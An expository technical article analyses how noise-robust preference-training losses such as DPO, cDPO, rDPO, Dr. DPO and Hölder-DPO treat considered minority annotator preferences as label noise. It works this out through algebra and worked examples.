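# When noise-robust preference training treats real disagreement as error

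## Preference labels, noise and disagreement

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the response they prefer. The prompt, responses and label together make up a preference pair. Annotators make mistakes, so researchers have designed training methods that limit the damage from wrong labels. But annotators also disagree for good reasons, and a label that records such a disagreement can be very hard to tell from a wrong one.

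*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, along with two responses. One works through a list of factors in 356 words. The other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. If 100 annotators compared the two and 80 chose the short response, the other 20 labels could be misclicks, or they could come from people who wanted help deciding and got none from the short answer.

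*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. If 20 of 100 annotators chose Zuma, almost everyone would put those choices down to error.

A mislabel is a label that its own annotator would withdraw after careful reconsideration. A minority preference is a considered preference held by fewer than half of the annotators asked about a pair. A pair is contested if careful annotators would disagree about it, as they plausibly would about the necklaces but not about the president.

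### From a choice to a training loss

To learn from such labels, a developer needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone starts from the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

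Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. In this model, everybody shares one score function, and any disagreement with it is due to chance. An 80–20 split therefore means only that one response is moderately better.

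In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the RLHF problem has a known form,

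$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model near it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference, and the language model's own probabilities can serve as the scores. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, so that the response's score is $\beta \log \rho(y)$. Write $y_w$ for the response labelled as preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The margin is the model's score for the first minus its score for the second,

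$$m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l),$$

and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. A negative margin means the model disagrees with the label: relative to the reference, its probabilities have shifted towards the response the annotator turned down.

Each label pulls on the model with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. At a margin of 3 that is about 0.05, and at a margin of −3 about 0.95, so DPO pushes hardest on exactly the labels the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. On the necklace pair the weights produce a neat balance. Once the model gives the short response an 80% chance, each of the 80 majority labels pulls with weight 0.2 and each of the 20 minority labels pulls the other way with weight 0.8. Both sides add up to 16 and, as far as this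 pair goes, training stops there. (This assumes that the developer trains on all 100 labels. Many take a majority vote first, and then the 20 are gone before training begins.)

DPO is no longer the preferred method for training the strongest models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that it can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most DPO now uses labels from a strong AI model. But researchers have developed most of the theory of noisy preference labels in the DPO setting.

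### The flip model

If all 20 minority labels are misclicks, the model should be more than 80% sure of the short response. The usual fix is to assume an error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips, assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The paper's reason was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the scores move apart. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the paper gave no source for the 10%.

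Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, state the version that is now standard. Every pair has a true preference, and the label the learner sees reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, which lies somewhere below one half. (Answering at random 10% of the time amounts to a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random answers come out right.) If $p$ is the true probability that people prefer a response, the learner sees them choose it with probability

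$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

The theory treats $\varepsilon$ as known, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Many robust losses (training objectives designed to limit how much wrong labels change the trained model) start from this assumption or a similar one.

If we apply the formula to the necklace pair with a flip rate of zero, the true share for the short response is the observed 80%. With a flip rate of 10% it is 87.5%, and with 20% it is 100%, which would mean that everyone prefers the short response and 20 people clicked wrong. The labels are the same in all three cases, and only the flip rate, which the developer sets, has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 5% and 20% as covering most real annotation noise. It introduces the flip rate by listing disagreement, mistakes and reversed labels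 together, as if one number could represent all of them.

The flip model assumes that two people who disagree can't both be right. It also ignores who the annotator is and what the pair is about, because every label flips independently with the same probability. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, are unusually open about counting disagreement as noise. They write that labels are unavoidably noisy because annotators' preferences differ, and they read agreement of 57% to 76% between annotators (some human, some AI) as noise of roughly 25% to 45%. Those rates look too high even if every disagreement comes from an annotator's error. Two annotators who each err independently at rate $\varepsilon$ disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so the same agreement figures would imply error rates of about 14%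 to 31%.

### Where an unexpected label comes from

At least five different things can put an annotator among the 20.

The simplest case is a slip, where the annotator meant to choose the short response but hit the wrong button, or was tired and lost track of which was which. The flip model describes this case well. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that trains agents with simulated human teachers, treats slips as random flips and separately models other human failings, such as giving too much weight to the end of a clip.

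An annotator can also misread the instructions. For example, the guidelines might say to reward thoroughness only when the user asks for it, and the annotator might reward it every time. The label is a mislabel, because the annotator would withdraw it once somebody explained the rule. But it isn't a random flip, because everyone who misread the rule that way will err in the same direction on every similar pair. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the first. It also reports that unclear guidelines make labels less consistent.

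Some of the 20 may have been nearly indifferent between the two answers and picked one because the form required it. Christiano's raters could mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, but many later interfaces offer only the two responses. A label given this way records at most a weak preference, but it isn't a mislabel, and the rater wouldn't bother to withdraw or defend it.

The labels that matter most here come from people who apply a different criterion or have a different background. The person who chose the 356-word response may value detail. That case comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in their two datasets. Another of their prompts is a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response is a plain-English introduction as a server and the other is a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the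 request. A further prompt asks about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically; one response rejects the idea and the other offers methods. Preferences can also depend on context. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. Background can mean experience, as in a study Xu and Jurgens cite in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Demographics often explain little of the difference on less socially charged tasks.

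Finally, some annotators label in bad faith. Some choose whatever label earns the most money for the least reading. Others may misreport their preferences on purpose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when a developer pools many people's labels into one model, an annotator can sometimes move the result closer to their own wishes by exaggerating. Such a strategic label is hard to classify because the annotator would stand by it even though it misreports what they prefer.

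Vote counts can't distinguish these cases. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced-choice labels reveal the overall balance of opinion on a pair but not the individual preferences behind it. At least three populations could produce the 80–20 split on the necklaces. Every annotator might have the same leaning and pick the short response four times out of five. Alternatively, 80 people might always pick the short response and 20 always pick the long one. Or 60 people might prefer the short response while the other 40 have no preference and split evenly, which also gives 80 and 20. Only the second population's split consists entirely of persistent disagreement, meaning differences that remain when the same people are asked again.

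### Hidden context

In many of these cases, the data lack what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the model. They motivate the idea with a hypothetical company that builds a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. One question is whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families, most of the feedback favours other content, and training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students lose information about how to afford college.

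In this example nobody makes a mistake. Let $z$ stand for the student's income group and $u(a,z)$ for how useful answer $a$ is to a student in that group. Each student reliably picks the more useful answer, so leaving ties aside, the data show $a$ beating $b$ with probability

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\big],$$

which here is 0.8 for the answer without the grant. A population that unanimously dislikes hearing about the grant and misclicks 20% of the time would produce the same figure. The reward model sees the prompt and the answers and never sees $z$.

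Annotator identity is only one kind of hidden context. Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness dataset combines comparisons that annotators made under two different criteria, and the criterion is also hidden in the pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random lapses of judgment as hidden context too, and model them as an unseen variable like any other. Finding hidden context in a dataset therefore shows that something outside the text influenced the choice, but not whether the minority labels are errors.

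### Three kinds of pluralism

If the 20 labels reflect considered preferences, what should a model do with them? Researchers study this question under the name pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing AI systems to serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits models to an average preference and so treats human variation as noise when it is signal. They define three ways for a model to do better, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still organizes the field around them.

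An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers, meaning those supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or by a substantial part of the population. The name comes from the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. The admissions chatbot would cover the Pell Grant along with everything else. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision leads to false balance.

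A steerably pluralistic model can take on a given viewpoint or attribute and answer in a way that faithfully reflects it. For example, the chatbot would mention the grant first if it were told that a student's family has a low income. Personalization is a form of this steering. The developer must choose which attributes to allow, and broad ones encourage stereotyping.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it serves the student badly, because a chatbot that mentions the Pell Grant in a random fifth of its conversations will miss most of the people who need it. Rafailov and colleagues make the related point that nobody wants a model to assert a misconception half the time because half of all people believe it.

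All three depend on the minority's labels affecting training, or on the developer learning about the minority in another way. A robust loss that discounts a label because the model assigns it a low probability may discount a considered minority preference along with the misclicks. A developer who adopted such a loss to guard against mistakes could then have a model that has learned less about the people who disagreed.

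## How robust losses weigh an improbable label

Suppose a developer trains on all 100 labels for the necklace pair, but with a robust loss instead of plain DPO. The choice of loss and its settings determine what happens to the 20 minority labels, and the effect in each case can be worked out with a little algebra.

Write $q$ for the share of labels that favour the majority answer (0.8 here) and $p$ for the probability that the trained model gives to that answer. Write $s$ for the probability that the model gives to one particular label. For the 80 majority labels $s = p$, and for the other 20 $s = 1-p$. Since $s = \sigma(m)$, a negative margin is the same thing as an $s$ below one half. If the loss on a label is $\ell(s)$, that label pushes its own margin upwards with weight

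$$w(s) = -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -s(1-s)\,\ell'(s),$$

and training on the pair comes to rest where the two sides push equally hard:

$$q\,w(p) = (1-q)\,w(1-p).$$

DPO uses the ordinary logistic loss, $\ell(s) = -\log s$, for which $w(s) = 1-s$. The balance then gives $p = q$, the 80% from the previous section.

This assumes that the model can fit the pair freely, unaffected by what it learns from other pairs. In real training, other pairs do affect the fit. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so $q$ is in practice the share of labels across pairs that the model can't tell apart. (With more than two responses, these shares must also be turned into a ranking, which is a separate problem.) The free fit still shows which probability each objective pushes the model toward. Most of the fitted probabilities below are derived from the published objectives, not reported in the papers.

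### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed a conservative version, cDPO, in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, which means training as if each label were only partly true:

$$\ell(s) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log s - \varepsilon\log(1-s), \qquad w(s) = 1 - s - \varepsilon.$$

Smoothing takes the same amount off every label's weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a label the model finds very improbable ($s = 0.01$) goes from 0.99 to 0.89 and hardly notices. A label with $s = 0.8$ loses half its weight, from 0.2 to 0.1. Above $s = 0.9$ the weight turns negative, and the label pulls the model back from being too sure of it. All of this favours the minority. The balance gives

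$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q),$$

which is 0.74 on the necklace pair, further from certainty than plain DPO. The formula is the flip model itself. If the labels already contain flips, smoothing acts like a second round of them.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues go the other way. Their loss, rDPO, subtracts the reversed label's loss where cDPO adds it:

$$\ell(s) = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log s + \varepsilon\log(1-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad w(s) = 1 - s + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

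They chose this form because it is unbiased. If each true label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss over the flips equals the DPO loss on the true label.

The weight may come as a surprise. One might expect a method that resists wrong labels to turn down the improbable ones, but rDPO gives them more weight than DPO does. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ every label gets an extra 0.125, whichever side it is on. The majority gains because it has more labels to collect the bonus. On the necklace pair, the 80 labels collect 10 extra units of push and the 20 labels collect 2.5. The two sides balance again at $p = 0.875$, where each pushes with a total of 20. In general

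$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which undoes the flip formula exactly, so the model ends at the corrected shares of the previous section, including 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Above that the loss on this pair has no minimum, and the margin grows until something else stops it.

A developer sets one $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, but the size of the minority varies from pair to pair. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learned probability of the majority preference is 0.625 for a 60–40 pair and 0.875 for the necklace pair. It goes to 1 for any pair whose minority is 10% or smaller, because the objective treats a minority no larger than $\varepsilon$ as entirely flipped labels.

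If the threshold is right, the correction works well. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-2 Large, complete film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs on which the classifier clearly preferred one review, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO's reviews earned a mean reward of 0.99, against 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. This ordering is consistent with the algebra. Flipping turns a unanimous pair into a 60–40 pair, to which DPO fits a preference probability of 0.60. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, rDPO restores that probability to 1, while cDPO's label smoothing lowers it to 0.52.

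By the paper's bound, the correction also needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to reach a given quality as DPO would need without noise. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add that rDPO is noise-tolerant only if $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate. Noise-tolerant here means that random flips leave the best model unchanged. They find that cDPO is noise-tolerant only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where $p$ is 0.5 for every pair and the model learns nothing.

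There is a third way to use the flip model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write it down and move on, because it is a biased estimate of the DPO loss. It scores the model on the probability of the label after flipping:

$$\ell(s) = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon(1-s)\big), \qquad w(s) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(1-s)}{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)s}.$$

This weight does fall to zero as $s$ does, but the fitted probability is again $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The two losses are built on the same assumption and both fit a probability of 0.875 for the necklace pair, even though one gives improbable labels more weight than DPO does and the other gives them almost none.

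### Dr. DPO

The correction needs a flip rate, which developers rarely know. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to do without one. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is a function of the whole dataset:

$$L = -\beta' \log\, \operatorname{mean}\big(s^{1/\beta'}\big), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s^{1/\beta'}(1-s)}{\operatorname{mean}\big(s^{1/\beta'}\big)},$$

where the mean runs over all labels. The factor $1-s$ comes from DPO. The factor $s^{1/\beta'}$ is new, and it shrinks the weight of labels the model finds improbable. The paper has a small example with two labels, one with a log-probability of −0.1 and a flipped one at −1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the new factor (divided by its mean) is about 2 for the good label and almost 0 for the flipped one. The default is $\beta' = 1$, at which the flipped label would keep a factor of about 0.58.

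The formula shifts weight towards labels the model already fits, which is the most favourable reweighting of the data. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe this as training against the worst case, in the tradition of distributionally robust optimization. That method prepares a model for the least favourable reweighting, which would emphasize the labels with the highest losses.

Minimizing $L$ means maximizing the mean of $s^{1/\beta'}$. The mean splits into separate contributions from each pair, so if the model can fit freely, each pair can be solved alone. For the necklace pair the quantity to maximize is

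$$q\,p^{1/\beta'} + (1-q)(1-p)^{1/\beta'}.$$

When $\beta'$ is above 1, the maximum lies where

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\operatorname{logit} q, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $\beta' = 2$ this doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds. The labels favour the short response 4 to 1, so the model ends at 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Very large values of $\beta'$ recover plain DPO. At the default of 1, the quantity is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$ and largest at $p = 1$ for any majority, so a 51–49 split gives the same result as a 99–1 split. Values of $\beta'$ below 1 also give $p = 1$.

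Wu and colleagues call $\beta' = 0.5$ conservative. They call $\beta' = 2$ risk-tolerant because it uses potentially noisy pairs. Even the risk-tolerant setting is severe for the minority, since it cuts a 20% share to 6%.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness data with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. With 40% of the training labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of the test pairs as their labels did, against 55.2% for DPO. With the original training labels it still led, by 66.2% to 63.6%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that those labels contain noise. That's plausible, but this accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher. A model that gives the short necklace answer 80% and one that gives it 100% get the same mark, so the test doesn't show whether the extra certainty was warranted. The paper's other measure is how often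 GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one the annotator chose. Oddly, this rose for Dr. DPO from 56.7% to 61.7% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the fact that DPO fits the model to the labels by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This measure is very sensitive to contamination. They replace it with a member of a more robust family, the density-power divergence. The objective they train on averages the following loss over the labels:

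$$\ell(s) = \gamma\,s^{1+\gamma} - (1+\gamma)\,s^{\gamma}, \qquad w(s) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,s^{\gamma}(1-s)^2.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how fast the weight falls as a label becomes improbable. Putting this weight into the balance and cancelling gives, for $\gamma$ below 2,

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \frac{\operatorname{logit} q}{2-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the loss is $(1-s)^2 - 1$, which is squared error on the probability apart from a constant, so the model reproduces the labels and gives the necklace pair a probability of 0.80. At $\gamma = 1.5$ the odds are squared, as in Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$, and $p$ is 0.94. As $\gamma$ approaches 2, $p$ approaches 1.

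The default is $\gamma = 2$, where the loss is $2s^3 - 3s^2$. Add the loss on a label to the loss on its reversal:

$$\ell(s) + \ell(1-s) = -1.$$

The sum is the same whatever the model predicts. So the minority's loss is just −1 minus the majority's, and the average loss on the pair is

$$q\,\ell(p) + (1-q)\big(-1-\ell(p)\big) = (2q-1)\,\ell(p) - (1-q).$$

For any $q$ above one half, minimizing this means minimizing $\ell(p)$, which happens at $p = 1$. The size of the majority affects how fast training reaches that point but does not change it.

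The same cancellation makes the loss tolerate random flips. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the average loss on a label becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) - \varepsilon$. This only rescales and shifts the original loss, so the best model stays the same for every flip rate below one half, and the rate need not be known. But a 60–40 split caused by flipping unanimous labels looks the same as one caused by people disagreeing, so a loss that restores the flipped labels to certainty also turns the real disagreement into certainty.

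The paper's comparison of settings is consistent with this. On film-review pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, the mean reward was 0.90 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.94 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.96 at $\gamma = 6$. In a free fit on those pairs, $\gamma = 1$ would stop at 0.60 and $\gamma = 2$ would go on to 1. The correct value here is 1, because the researchers had again kept only pairs with a clear winner.

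The drive to certainty doesn't come from the density-power divergence itself. In the original formula the term with the power $1+\gamma$ is an integral over every possible outcome, and it penalizes confidence whether or not anyone chose that outcome. Fujisawa and colleagues found this integral intractable and put an average over the observed labels in its place. They list the coarse approximation among the paper's limitations. On a single pair, though, there are only two outcomes to add up, and the loss would be

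$$\gamma\big(s^{1+\gamma} + (1-s)^{1+\gamma}\big) - (1+\gamma)\,s^{\gamma}.$$

This version gives $p = q$ for every positive $\gamma$. It would keep the 80–20 split at the default setting and leave the artificially flipped pairs at 60–40. In a free fit, the tolerance to flips at $\gamma = 2$ therefore comes from the approximation.

### Mixing a tolerant loss with DPO

Other losses have the constant-sum property, including $1-s$. At its default setting, Dr. DPO maximizes the mean of $s$, which is equivalent to minimizing the mean of $1-s$. Liang and colleagues use $1-s$ as a component of their loss and prove that, on its own, it drives the fitted probability to 1 whenever the true probability is above one half, and to 0 whenever it is below.

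They don't use it alone. Their full loss is proportional to

$$-\log s + \alpha(1-s), \qquad w(s) \propto (1-s)(1+\alpha s),$$

and one of their reasons for keeping some of the DPO loss is that its softer optimum might avoid discrimination against minorities. The amount they keep is small. In their main experiments $\alpha$ is 14, which takes the necklace pair to 0.98. The lowest value they tried, 6, takes it to 0.95, and the highest, 30, to 0.99.

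In their results, a smaller $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarization, so the right value may depend on the task. They suggest that a smaller value leads to more varied answers, and that summarization is the more objective task.

### The redescending property

Fujisawa and colleagues argue for a strict standard of robustness from classical statistics, the redescending property. It is defined using the influence function, which measures how fast the fitted parameters change as a small amount of contamination is mixed into the data. A method is redescending if this influence falls back to zero as the contamination becomes more extreme. For example, if one record in a town's data gives an age of 400, the plain mean age moves a lot. A redescending estimate ignores the record, because a value so far from the rest is almost certainly a typing error.

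A preference label becomes extreme as its margin goes to minus infinity and $s$ goes to zero. The part of the influence that depends on the flipped label is its weight $w(s)$ times a gradient that the theory assumes is bounded, so this part vanishes if the weight goes to zero. DPO's weight tends to 1, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, cDPO's tends to 0.9 and rDPO's to 1.125, so none of these three losses redescends. Hölder-DPO's weight goes to zero for any positive $\gamma$.

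Fujisawa and colleagues say that no earlier method, including Dr. DPO, had the property. This looks like a mistake. Their proof divides a flipped label's factor $s^{1/\beta'}$ by the average of that factor over flipped labels alone. If there is only one flipped label, the ratio is always 1, however improbable the label. But in Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues divide by the average over the whole dataset, which stays well above zero when a few labels become improbable. The weight of an improbable label therefore vanishes, so Dr. DPO also redescends, as does the likelihood that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues passed over.

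Preference labels also differ from ages because an age can be far from every other age in the data, while a label has only two possible values, both of them ordinary. A label is extreme only when the model is confident in the other value, so the method can detect errors only as well as the model can.

### The tail assumption

To get from low influence to the recovery of clean preferences, Fujisawa and colleagues need an assumption about where the errors are. They suppose that some setting of the model matches the clean distribution exactly, and that near this setting the flipped labels satisfy

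$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{flipped}}\big[s^{\gamma}\big] \approx 0.$$

The assumption allows a large share of labels to be flipped, as long as each flipped label lies in the tail, where the true model gives it almost no probability.

That is reasonable for the question about the South African president. If 99% of careful annotators would pick Ramaphosa and $\gamma = 2$, the average of $s^2$ is about 0.01 for a random annotator's label that has been reversed, compared with 0.97 for one left alone.

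On the necklace pair, suppose the true split is 80–20. A reversed label favours the long response 80% of the time, with $s = 0.2$, and the short response 20% of the time, with $s = 0.8$. The average of $s^2$ is then 0.16, which isn't close to zero, compared with 0.52 for unreversed labels. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks both averages, but the average for reversed labels never falls below one quarter of the average for unreversed labels.

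A carefully considered minority label fits the assumption even less well. The clean distribution should produce such a label with probability 0.2, so in the paper's terms it isn't contamination. But the paper ranks labels by $s$ to find the mislabels, and on this pair every minority label has a lower $s$ than every majority label.

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge this in their broader impact statement, writing that they take the majority opinion in the training data as the target and filter out minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, where people tend to share a standard, but inappropriate and potentially harmful for forming opinions or for deliberation. The necklace question also lacks a shared standard, though it is hardly a matter of deliberation.

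### The necklace pair under each loss

The losses use different scales, so the third column of the table shows each loss's weight on a very improbable label ($s = 0.01$) divided by its weight on a label at even odds ($s = 0.5$).

| Loss and setting | Weight, up to a constant | Weight at 0.01 relative to 0.5 | Fitted $p$ when $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $1-s$ | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $1-s-\varepsilon$ | 2.2 | 0.74 |
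| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $1-s+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 1.8 | 0.875 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | as above | 1.6 | 1 |
| Flip-model likelihood, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $s(1-s)/(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)s)$ | 0.18 | 0.875 |
| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | $(1-s)(1+\alpha s)$ | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | $s^{1/\beta'}(1-s)$ | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ (default) | as above | 0.040 | 1 |
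| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | $s^{\gamma}(1-s)^2$ | 0.078 | 0.80 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 1.5$ | as above | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ (default) | as above | 0.0016 | 1 |

In the table, losses that give less weight to improbable labels do not always leave the minority worse off. Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 1$ has a redescending weight and preserves the minority's full 20%, while rDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives improbable labels more weight than DPO does and leaves the minority with 0%.

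The outcome depends on whether the loss treats a label and its reversal alike. Each of these weights equals DPO's weight times an adjustment, $w(s) = (1-s)\,k(s)$. Setting $p = q in the balance shows that the model reproduces the observed share if and only if $k(q) = k(1-q)$. For Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 1$, the adjustment is proportional to $s(1-s)$, which is the same for both sides of a pair, so the loss reduces the weight of every label on a pair the model is sure about, whichever response the label prefers. Dr. DPO's adjustment is $s^{1/\beta'}$, up to a constant, and favours the response the model already prefers. rDPO's adjustment does too, while cDPO's favours the other response.

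Whether a robust loss suppresses a minority depends on the objective and its settings. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO do suppress it at their default settings. Keeping the observed share isn't necessarily right, though, because the 20 labels may be misclicks, and the balance equation is the same whatever the reason for a label.

### When other pairs interfere

Even if a loss preserves the split in labels when the model fits each pair independently, it can still neglect a minority when the model generalizes from one pair to another. In the admissions chatbot example, most of the feedback favoured answers that left out the Pell Grant. Suppose that questions about paying for college come mainly from low-income students, who want to hear about the grant. These students are the majority on those questions, but if the model has already applied the general pattern there, it may give their labels a probability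 of 0.01 before it has trained on many of them.

DPO gives a large weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability, so the model corrects itself quickly. At its default setting, Hölder-DPO gives each of these labels about 0.2% of the weight it would give at even odds. Its updates still move the model in the right direction, but there may not be enough training for them to matter.

With more extreme settings, training can move the model towards the minority answer. For $\gamma$ above 2, or $\beta'$ below 1, the balance point on a pair is unstable, and training moves the model away from it. With an 80–20 split and $\gamma = 4$, the model moves towards the majority answer only if it starts out giving that answer a probability above one third. Below that, the 20 minority labels have more total influence than the 80 majority labels, because the model already gives the minority answer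 a higher probability. For Dr. DPO at the conservative setting of $\beta' = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2. DPO-style training starts with the model equal to its reference, so every pair begins at 0.5, above both thresholds, and can fall below them only through learning from other pairs.

Even Hölder-DPO at $\gamma = 1$, which preserves the necklace split, would initially give the low-income students' labels about 8% of the weight they would have at even odds.

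## From shares of opinion to one ranking

Ordinary training already suppresses minority preferences, so robust losses should be judged by how much further they suppress them. For the necklace pair, plain DPO fits an 80% probability that a person prefers the short response, which is different from the probability that the model writes it. The 80% corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. Because a DPO score is $\beta\log\rho$, this difference multiplies the odds of the short response against the long one by $4^{1/\beta}$, relative to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is about a million. Unless the reference model strongly favoured the long response, a fully trained model would almost never give the answer that 20 of the 100 annotators preferred.

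The finished model therefore depends most on which response gets the higher score. DPO and all the robust losses above favour the majority's choice when there are two responses, but these losses can produce different rankings when there are three or more.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which order the ordinary loss produces when hidden context affects the labels. Take one prompt and a finite set of responses, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labels that choose $y$ over $z$. The Borda count of a response, named after an 18th-century voting reformer, is its average probability of beating another response:

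$$B(y) = \operatorname{mean}_z\, P(y \succ z).$$

Their theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting gives $y$ a higher score than $z$ exactly when $B(y) > B(z)$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

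$$\operatorname{mean}_z\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = B(y).$$

So the model has to match each response's average win rate but not the individual shares. If we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, the left side of the equation is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to work by Zermelo that predates Bradley and Terry.

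The Borda count does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. In the Pell Grant example, a low-income student's urgent need and a richer student's mild annoyance each count only as a percentile. Telling students about the grant has the higher average benefit but the lower Borda count, so the ordinary loss ranks it lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be quite dangerous.

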